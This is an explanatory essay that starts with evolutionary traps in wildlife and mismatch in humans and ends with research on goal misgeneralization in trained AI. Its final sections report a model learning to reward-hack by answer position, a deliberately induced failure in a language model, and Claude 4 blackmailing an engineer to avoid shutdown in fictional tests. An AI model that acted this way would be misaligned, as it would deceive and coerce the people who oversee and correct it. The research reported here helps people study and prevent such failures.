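People can reduce the harm from a trap by lowering the share of animals it catches or by making it less harmful to those it does catch. The average loss equals that share multiplied by how much worse each caught animal does there than elsewhere, so halving either number halves the loss.

Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, give examples of both. Making a trap less harmful suits cases where the animals' preference is hard to change but the danger is easier to reduce. Young African penguins, for example, swim to cold, plankton-rich waters that were full of sardines and anchovies until overfishing depleted them. Experimental limits on fishing helped more chicks survive and raised the population's annual growth rate by up to one percentage point. That is a small gain for a population that has been shrinking by 5.6%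 a year.

People can't make a road a good place for mayfly eggs, so they have to remove what attracts the mayflies to it. This requires knowing which cue misleads the animals and having somewhere better for them to go. According to Robertson and Blumstein, male beetles stopped mating with beer bottles and went back to females because the manufacturer removed the raised glass beads from the design.

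Solar panels polarize light as dark water does, so insects lay eggs on them. A partial remedy can backfire. One anti-reflective glass attracted fewer horseflies than smooth glass but more mayflies, perhaps because it looked like calm water to them. Painting a grid of thin white lines on a panel greatly reduces the attraction but covers 1–5% of the area that collects light.

Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, tested a clear plastic coating moulded from rose petals. Its microscopic cones scatter light, so the reflection is usually weakly polarized or not horizontally polarized. In field tests in Hungary, smooth black plastic drew about 25 times as many mayfly landings and 12 times as many horsefly landings as the coating. When the researchers covered the coating with smooth glass, it drew 14 times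 as many mayfly landings and 17 times as many horsefly landings as it did uncovered, which confirms that the rough outer surface reduced landings.

In pilot tests, the petal surface attracted no mayflies or horseflies, even when it was the only surface available. The coating also lets more light into a solar cell. Fritz and colleagues ran the insect tests on blackened panels instead of working ones, but both kinds of panel polarized light in much the same way.

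Street lamps on bridges draw mayflies away from the river. Turning off the lamps would be the simplest solution, but drivers often need them. Egri, Száz and colleagues (2017), in *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges*, instead made the river more attractive. On each of two tributaries of the Danube, they hung two bright lamps under a bridge, facing downstream. During an evening's swarm, they switched these beacons off three times, for a few minutes each time, and photographed the nearest street lamps throughout.

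While the beacons were on, practically no mayflies left the river. After each of the first two switch-offs, they surged to the street lamps, where one photograph showed 1,620 of them. The third switch-off had little effect because the swarm was ending. The experiment shows convincingly that the beacons keep females over the water, although nobody counted the eggs they laid there. Egri and colleagues used ordinary light even though these mayflies prefer polarized light, because a polarizing filter removes at least half of a lamp's brightness, which cancels most of the benefit of polarization.

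The effect of turtle-safe lighting is much less certain. Since the early 2000s, Florida's wildlife agency has promoted longer-wavelength lamps and fittings that point light downwards. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations, and a power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein credit "these and other conservation efforts" with a 100-fold rise in green turtle nests. But, as in Pinellas County, most of the nesting females probably hatched before the lights changed. Comparing the share of hatchlings that reach the sea before and after a change of lamps would be a better test.

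### Traps set on purpose

Wildlife managers also set evolutionary traps to get rid of pests. One campaign removed more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters killed about 99% of them by ordinary means, but the last few were the hardest to find. Managers then put radio collars on captured females and released them, and these "Judas goats" joined the remaining goats and led the hunters to them. To draw out wary males, managers sterilized the females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat.

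Farmers can protect maize in a similar way. Researchers identified the plant scents that attract stem-boring moths, then looked for plants that give off many of these scents but are poor food for the larvae. Rows of these plants around a field draw the moths away from the maize.

The best evidence on which traps do the most damage comes from traps people created unintentionally. Robertson and colleagues combined results from 27 papers on such traps, the same papers that Faunalytics summarized, so the results don't measure how well pest control works. On average, the traps lowered survival or reproduction by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference between severe and equal-preference traps was uncertain because the margins of error overlapped, but the greater harm from traps with added attraction was statistically significant.

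This suggests that an added lure holds animals more strongly than a familiar cue that has lost its value, but it doesn't show which kinds of cue are strongest. Many successful pest traps use the scent of a mate or a food plant, perhaps partly because people can copy scents easily. Where lamps shine on polarizing surfaces, water insects seem to respond more to the lamps than to the polarization. Some animals need several cues together. The beetles that mated with brown bottles ignored green ones, so size and texture were not enough without the right colour.

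Pests can escape deliberate traps by learning or evolving, just as other animals escape accidental ones. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend using several cues at once, so an animal that stops responding to one still responds to the others. They also suggest changing the cues from time to time and exploiting behaviour that has little genetic variation within the species. Even without such measures, escape can be slow. Red-legged frogs in North America took 70 years to evolve avoidance of introduced bullfrogs.

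## Environmental mismatch in humans

People also live in surroundings that differ from those in which their traits evolved. Biologists usually call the resulting problems mismatches rather than traps. "Mismatch" is a broader term that also covers problems that do not involve a choice.

### What the word covers

In 2016, the philosopher Nathan Cofnas defined a mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it, or makes the trait worse at producing it. Applying this definition requires specifying the trait's selected function. A mismatch in this sense need not be harmful. For example, mice that live where there are no cats can't use their ability to escape from cats, so the ability no longer performs its function, but the mice are better off.

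Researchers in medicine and psychology often use the word "mismatch" more loosely. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, applies it whenever a new environment no longer favours gene variants that used to be adaptive. *Mind the gap*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring mismatched lifestyles, attributes many modern health problems to how different modern life is in general from ancestral life. Used this loosely, the word can cover almost any modern complaint. *Stranger in a strange land* (2020) lists depression, anxiety, obesity, short-sightedness, insomnia, breast cancer and dental problems among the conditions that researchers have called mismatches.

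Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, reduce the biological uses to one comparison. A trait $P$ is mismatched to its actual environment $E_m$ if it does worse there than in some reference environment $E_r$:

$$f(P,E_m) < f(P,E_r)$$

Here $f$ is a measure of success, usually fitness. The mice without cats do no worse than their ancestors did, so they are not mismatched in this sense.

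The reference environment can be as recent as a person's own early life. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel attributed the rise of type 2 diabetes to genes adapted to an older food supply. This is an evolutionary mismatch, which arises across generations because the environment changes faster than the population can adapt. In a rival explanation from 1992, the foetus of a poorly nourished mother develops a body suited to scarcity, but the child grows up with plenty of food. This is a developmental mismatch between conditions in early life and adulthood.

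A developmental mismatch can happen in a normal environment. Some water fleas grow armour when they detect chemical traces of predators, but the cue is imperfect, and a few armoured fleas end up in pools without predators. The two kinds of mismatch can also combine. Infants form tastes partly from flavours in their mothers' milk, so a baby fed on formula may learn to avoid vegetables.

*Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (Pelletier and Coltman, 2018) classifies evolutionary traps as mismatches in cue-response systems. Many other mismatches involve neither a choice nor a cue. For example, pale peppered moths lost their camouflage when factory smoke killed the pale lichens on English trees in the nineteenth century, although their colour had developed normally and they had not misread any cue.

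### What would confirm a mismatch

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria for attributing a condition to mismatch. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. A feature that differs between the two environments should account for it. Researchers should find the physiological or molecular mechanism by which that feature causes the condition. At the genetic level, this means finding a variant that selection once favoured or at least tolerated, and that now does harm.

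Researchers can't observe the ancestral environment directly, so they compare industrial populations with people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lea and colleagues caution that these people are not ancestral populations and that no human group has ever matched its environment perfectly. But these groups eat little processed food and get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in post-industrial societies.

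Heart disease meets the first two criteria well. It is very rare in these groups, and people in industrial countries who are about as active have similarly low rates. Only a handful of cases have clear genetic evidence. In one, variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, parasites widespread in Africa. Selection made the variants common there, but they raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans.

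### Short-sightedness

A short-sighted eye has usually grown too long, so distant objects come into focus in front of the retina. *Mesopic Illumination in Natural Environments* reports that in experiments on fish, birds and mammals, growing eyes adjusted their length to the focus of the image on the retina. This mechanism was presumably selected because it produces clear sight, and the mismatch hypothesis is that modern childhood disrupts it.

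Myopia has spread too fast for genetic change to be the cause. *Optical and Visual Diet in Myopia* reports that its worldwide prevalence has doubled in three decades, and that 80–90% of children in the cities of East and Southeast Asia are short-sighted before they finish secondary school. *The Visual Effects of Intraocular Colored Filters* recounts that very few Indigenous Alaskans were short-sighted until compulsory schooling and a Westernized way of life arrived. But so much changed at once in these places that the comparison can't identify the cause.

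Randomized trials can isolate the effect of one candidate cause of short-sightedness, time outdoors. *Interventions to increase time spent outdoors* (2024), a review from the medical research network Cochrane, covers five trials with 10,733 primary-school children. In the three trials that reported new cases after two years, 22.5% of the children encouraged to go outside had become short-sighted, compared with 26.7% of the others. In the one trial with three-year figures, the gap was wider, at 30.5% against 39.8%, but the margin of error just included no effect.

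Time outdoors therefore seems to protect children's sight, though most of the expected cases still occurred in the trials. Indoor life could have a larger effect than these results show, because the trials added only a little daylight to children's days. A trial in Shanghai, for example, offered an extra 40 or 80 minutes a day.

*Time outdoors prevents myopia in hyperopic children* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 3,194 children in the Shanghai trial, who wore watches that recorded their time outdoors. Among children who were still long-sighted, as young children often are, more time outdoors was associated with a slower shift towards short-sightedness, up to about two hours a day. Among children already close to short-sightedness, the researchers found no significant effect. They grouped children by how long they actually spent outside rather than by random assignment,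 so other differences between the children could have affected the results. The finding for children close to short-sightedness also conflicts with another trial, in which 19.6% of such children became short-sighted with extra time outdoors and 37.8% without it.

It is also unclear how being outside helps children's eyes. The usual suggestion is bright light, but outdoor scenes also contain more fine detail than plain walls. Pan, Wen and colleagues, in *Outdoor Scene Classrooms arrest myopia development*, tested the effect of this detail at a school in Yunnan, China. They covered the walls, ceilings, floors and desks of five classrooms with detailed pictures of trees and sky, and left five others plain. After a year, the children's eyes had shifted towards short-sightedness by an average of 0.49 dioptres (the unit of lens strength) in the decorated rooms and 0.66 in the plain ones. New cases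 of short-sightedness were not significantly less common in the decorated rooms (13.1% against 16.3%). Ten classes in one school are a small sample, but if the result holds, children could get part of the benefit of being outside while indoors.

Schooling seems to have an effect of its own. *Optical Strategy Utilizing Contrast Modulation to Slow Myopia* cites large studies in which children with a heavier academic load were more often short-sighted than others of the same age. *Evolutionary medicine* adds a third possibility, that richer food makes bodies taller and eyes longer. The case for some mismatch is strong, but it is still unclear which feature of modern life matters most. Short-sightedness is not an evolutionary trap, because children do not choose how long their eyes grow.

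### Diet and obesity

Obesity might be a mismatch because people in rich countries eat more than their ancestors did, or because they use less energy. Researchers can measure energy use in daily life with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, whereas the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which the hydrogen and oxygen leave shows how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and therefore how much energy they used.

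*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. The Hadza were more active than Westerners but used about as much energy per day, after adjusting for body size. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. Differences in energy use accounted for only about a tenth of the extra body fat that goes with economic development.

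People can be far more active without using much more energy. One explanation, which *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* adopts, is that the body keeps its total energy use fairly constant. Shuar children, whose families live by small-scale farming in Amazonia, use about as much energy as children in industrial countries, but more of it goes to activity and fighting infection, and less to growth. Inactivity can still be bad for the heart even if it explains little of the rise in obesity.

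Food is the remaining explanation. In the 25 populations with suitable data, McGrosky and colleagues found more body fat where people ate a larger share of ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals). Populations differ in many other ways, so controlled feeding studies are a better test. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, had 20 adults live in a research clinic and eat an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for two weeks each. The meals offered on both diets had the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories more per day on the ultra-processed diet.

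A longer trial complicates this result. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England two eight-week diets, both of which followed national advice on healthy eating. Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food, so ultra-processed food did not make them gain weight when the diet was otherwise sound. They had previously got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, so both diets were probably better than what they usually ate.

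McGrosky's team will next try to identify which aspects of diet are most to blame, according to Duke University, where some of the team work. Feeding studies also can't show what human appetite evolved to do. The usual account, Neel's, is that selection favoured people who stored fat when food was plentiful. Lea and colleagues mention a gene variant with signs of past selection in Samoans, a population prone to severe obesity on a Western diet, but one such variant is weak evidence for a claim about the whole species.

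Obesity resembles a trap more than short-sightedness does, because people choose food partly by its taste, and sweetness and fat used to be good signs of energy, which was scarce. But none of these studies measured whether the preferred diet also lowers fitness, as it would in a true trap.

### Contraception and small families

Contraception lets people have sex without having children. If selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, this is a mismatch almost by definition. Whether the mismatch explains why people now have so few children is a harder question.

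Selection plausibly gave people a desire for sex, an attachment to infants and a concern for status. As long as sex regularly led to pregnancy, a separate wish for as many descendants as possible would have added little. This is an inference from how people behave now, since nobody can observe the motives of people 50,000 years ago. Many people do want children for their own sake, but few try to have as many as they could raise.

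The United Nations estimates that the world average fell from about five births per woman in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024. In South Korea, the figure fell to 0.72 in 2023, about a third of what a population needs to replace itself.

However, the timing suggests that modern contraception was not the only cause. French birth rates began a lasting fall in the late eighteenth century and English ones in the 1870s, but the contraceptive pill did not go on sale until 1960. Birth rates also rose for a time in many rich countries after the Second World War. Many earlier couples already wanted small families and limited births by withdrawal and abstinence, among other methods. Better contraception made small families easier to achieve.

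Wanting a small family could be adaptive if parents with fewer children can give each a better start and so end up with more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but they did not make up for their smaller numbers by having more children themselves. Small families therefore seem to reduce fitness, at least over the few generations in the records.

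Another difference is that a mayfly over a road has been misled, whereas a couple using contraception know that sex will probably not lead to a child and intend that outcome.

### Objections and replies

Claims about mismatch depend on assumptions about past environments. The psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in the 1960s for the setting in which human behaviour evolved. Critics argue that there was no single setting, because people altered their surroundings and lived in many places while any given trait was evolving.

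Griffiths and Bourrat answer that, in a model of natural selection, the phrase stands for a weighted summary of all the environments that shaped the trait, so it need not refer to a particular place or period. This definition works best for conditions that stayed much the same until recently. Their example is gut worms, which infected people throughout human evolution and have almost vanished from rich countries. Daylight is probably similar, since ancestral children did not spend their days in classrooms. The definition works less well for diet, which varied widely with place and season.

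Humans have also kept evolving. Many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept cattle, and some populations have adapted to life at high altitude. Neel suspected that Europeans had partly adapted to diets high in fat and salt. But selection has almost no time to respond to a condition that becomes twice as common within three decades. Australian black snakes took up to 23 generations to stop eating toads, and 23 human generations take about 600 years.

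Another complaint is that many mismatch claims are untested stories. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, point to a critique of adaptationist logic, the habit of assuming that a trait exists because selection favoured it. One such story is that people like lawns because the human mind evolved on the African savannah. Its defenders cite children who had never seen a savannah but preferred photographs of one to other landscapes. That is some evidence of a preference, but it doesn't show where the preference came from or that lawns exploit it. Lea and colleagues' criteria are a fair reply because they allow a claim to be tested and rejected on several grounds. By those criteria, most of the conditions on the long lists are still hypotheses.

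Environmental mismatch can harm wellbeing without reducing fitness. Heart disease often kills people after they have raised their children, and the human population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion since 1800. Conversely, contraception lowers fitness but has improved many lives. Doctors have good reason to care more about health than about numbers of descendants, but writers on mismatch should state whether they mean harm to wellbeing or loss of fitness.

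### Fourteen traps for whole societies

Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, apply the idea of a trap to humanity as a whole. They ask whether industrial societies are like seabirds that eat plastic because they can't tell it from food. For a process to count as a possible trap, it has to have begun as something useful, to harm human wellbeing worldwide or be expected to, and to have some mechanism that makes it hard to reverse. They name 14:

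| Group | Traps |
|---|---|
| Global | Oversimplified systems, growth for its own sake, ecological overshoot, international division, contagion |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology such as nuclear weapons, technological autonomy, misinformation |
| Structural | Short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, loss of local social ties |

Jørgensen and colleagues relied on expert judgement, whereas biologists who study animal traps measure preference and fitness. They surveyed staff at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, then asked ten co-authors to suggest traps, and settled the list in two half-day workshops. Three co-authors then used published data and their own expertise to rate how far each trap had advanced, and judged that 12 of the 14 might already be hard to escape.

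Jørgensen and colleagues also replaced fitness with wellbeing, because humans pass on culture as well as genes and can pursue goals of their own. This is reasonable for societies, which do not leave offspring as animals do, but the traps they describe therefore have less in common with the mayflies' than the shared name suggests. There is only one global society, so nobody can compare it with one that took a different path. They present their assessment as a first step and invite others to scrutinize it.

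Misaligned AI falls under the technological autonomy trap, the risk that reliance on automation will backfire if the systems stop serving human needs. The authors rate this trap as one of the two least advanced but growing, citing rising investment in AI and robotics and new forms such as generative AI and self-driving cars. These trends show growing reliance on such systems, but not whether any of them has learned the wrong goal.

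## Goal misgeneralization in trained policies

Researchers have trained several AI systems that learned the wrong goal, mostly small programs that play simple games. Because the researchers set the reward themselves, they could check that it was correct, which outsiders can rarely do for a commercial system. The clearest case is still the program that ran past the coin. Later experiments help explain why a policy learns one goal rather than another, and in some, changing the training prevented the failure.

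### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. It occurs when a policy gets low reward after a distribution shift but still behaves as though it were pursuing some goal. To make the second condition exact, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the policy takes. Either an agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or a "device" is following a fixed routine $d$ that optimizes nothing. Nobody knows $R$ or $d$ beforehand, so each explanation averages over the possibilities:

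$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each reward function or routine is before anyone observes the policy. The policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths in the new setting.

Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a policy was an agent, using policies that moved around a small grid with a goal square. One policy kept moving to the place where the goal had been in training, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, and its probability was 0.07.

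The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so in their other experiments they looked for a simple goal that fitted the behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also does not specify how low "low reward" has to be.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined the term for any learning system. They call a system capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example by changing its instructions or training it a little more. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally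 or want anything.

The definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Suppose the agent in the coin game can recognize a coin only when the coin is next to a wall. Running past a coin in the middle of the level is still goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure unless a little extra training would teach the agent to go to the coin.

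Both definitions exclude systems that simply stop working. Reward misspecification is different again, because there the unwanted behaviour earns a high score:

| Failure | Does the system act competently? | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Low |
| Reward misspecification | Yes | High |

Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification requires knowing the training reward. The reward is easy to identify in a game where a coin is worth 10 points, but much harder to identify for a language model that has gone through several kinds of training.

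### Experiments in games

Langosco and colleagues tested how persistent the wrong goal was by training more coin-game agents on a mix of levels, most with the coin at the right-hand end and the rest with it in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Agents they trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. An agent trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had evidently been running into coins by accident.

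This behaviour fits the proxy goal "go right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To investigate, Langosco and colleagues used the agent's value estimate, a running prediction of how much reward lies ahead, which the training method produces and uses to guide changes to the policy. They compared the estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

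Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right, even though the value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. A policy that followed the estimate would have stayed there. The same training had therefore produced different proxies in the value estimate and the policy. They conclude that a policy might pursue the wrong goal even if its value estimate were correct.

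In one maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines. The training reward was equally consistent with "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", and the agent had no information about which goal the designers intended.

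In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent needed only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

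Shah and colleagues observed similar hoarding in a game where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. A shield destroys the next monster that touches the agent. Some agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and they got fewer apples than agents trained on long games. The failure was partial, since they had not switched to shields entirely. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered stretches without monsters, and they did almost exactly as well as agents trained on 200-step games.

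The experimenters had designed these games so that the intended and learned goals would lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in an agent that another team had built to learn by imitation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Unlike the coin-game agent, it received its past rewards as part of its observations, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

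A policy can itself cause the distribution shift. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters removed the small chance that trees would return to bare ground, the agent wiped them out permanently.

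### What decides which goal a policy learns

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new environments, and some proxy goal must correlate with the reward during training but diverge from it later. Most realistic training meets both preconditions, so meeting them doesn't determine whether a policy will learn the proxy.

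The most obvious influence is how often training separates the goals. Shah and colleagues give an example simple enough to work through by hand. A program learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, by studying her past choices. It scores each flight as

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\times\text{cost}+\theta_{\text{stops}}\times\text{stops}+\theta_{\text{night}}\times\text{night}$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The program happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. One of the choices it learned from was between these three flights:

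| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice chose. Her other past choice also included only one non-stop flight, so any rule that penalizes stops heavily enough fits both choices. But if the program must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9, it scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight. Alice would score them −4 and −12. A single past choice between two such flights would have ruled out the program's weights.

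Neural networks may need more than a few such cases to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mazes in which a small share of the layouts separated the proxy from the intended goal. When the proxy was a corner where the cheese usually lay, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of layouts had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of keys and chests, but about 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. Since 2% made such a difference in the coin game, the share needed seems to vary with the task and the proxy.

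Simplicity matters too, but it is hard to predict which rules will be simple for a network to learn. The agent that chose the yellow gem put colour before shape, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They trained 12 agents to reach a single kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained copies of them on a second kind of object to produce 96 more. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

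The agents' preferences were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had only seen one object at a time. Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour did, the reverse of the result in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The objects and the training both differed from those in the maze, and neither experiment shows which difference caused the reversal.

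The order of training also mattered, and reversing it could change the result considerably. Agents were still attracted to features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. An agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to value red strongly and rings only weakly. The last task in training is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will pursue.

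Frequent feedback may also favour a proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent in keys and chests learned to value keys partly for this reason, since it had to pick one up before it could open a chest. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of frequent feedback from that of simplicity, because they didn't vary how often the agent found keys while holding everything else fixed.

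### Training on the layouts a policy handles worst

If too few training layouts require different behavior for the intended goal and the proxy goal, one remedy is to find such layouts and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed this idea for what they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which these layouts make up a larger share after training than during it.

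Their method relies on regret, the gap between the return a policy earns on a layout $\theta$ and the highest return possible there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so it can neglect a rare layout. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\,G(\pi;\theta)$$

A policy that can see the whole layout could, in principle, act optimally on every layout, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If minimax-regret training gets within a margin $\varepsilon$ of that, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every layout, and therefore on average over any mixture of them. In the earlier mouse-and-cheese example, $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, and ordinary training could leave a policy that lost more than 0.45 after the shift. Minimax-regret training to within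 the same margin would limit the loss to at most 0.01.

In practice, nobody can check every layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing algorithms that store the layouts with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them. Both find new layouts by sampling from the original training mixture, and one also makes small random edits to stored layouts. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret on layouts that put it there, so those layouts accumulate in the store until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

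Both algorithms prevented the failure in the corner maze when only 1% of layouts had displaced cheese, while ordinary training needed 10%. The editing algorithm did best when the researchers supplied the exact maximum return for each layout. With that information, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share they tried, down to one layout in 100,000.

The highest possible return on a layout is rarely known exactly outside a simple maze. In practice, it is estimated by the best return the agent has achieved on that layout, which can be far too low. In the keys and chests environment, the agent rarely achieved a high return when chests were scarce, so the algorithm underestimated the agent's regret on the layouts that mattered. Using this estimate, the editing algorithm did worse than ordinary training.

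The method also fails if no training layout separates the goals, unless the edits happen to create one. And it assumes the reward is still correct in rare situations, which designers may not have thought about carefully.

Shah and colleagues point out that varied training has limits as a remedy, because many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training and designers can't vary them all. They suggest keeping several policies that fit the training data equally well and asking a person whenever the policies disagree. A system that acts only when all the policies agree might ask too often to be useful.

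### The same failure in language models

Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer prompts for the values of two unknowns and then calculates a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6. The examples were consistent both with asking for whatever values are needed and with always asking a question first.

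*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles the coin game. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training was A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a failure of this kind in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked A correctly and refuses questions marked B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appear under both marks. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions marked A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy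 on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero.

A simplified model explains why. Let $w_i$ be the share of answers that come from character $i$, and $r_i$ that character's average reward on the training questions. If training adjusts only the shares, through an underlying score $\eta_i$ for each character, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the answers. A character's score rises if it earns more than this average on the training questions. Its behaviour on other questions does not appear in the equation, so training can promote a character that does very badly elsewhere.

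The model could still answer, since the questions were identical, but refusing takes hardly any competence. Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version in which the characters, instead of refusing, gave the letter after the correct one. To do that consistently, the model has to work out the right answer first. The same pattern appeared, so this version better matches Shah and colleagues' definition. The result shows that such a failure can happen in a language model, but not how often it happens without intervention, because the researchers had put both characters there.

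Earlier training can also determine how a model generalizes from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. This resembles Brown and Young's finding that early targets continue to influence agents in a maze.

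### Which alignment training carries over

Alignment training needs to make language models behave well even in situations their developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where it did not. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had found that Claude 4 sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

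Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the alignment training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the tests the model worked by itself and could use tools such as email. They suspect that, in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

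The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

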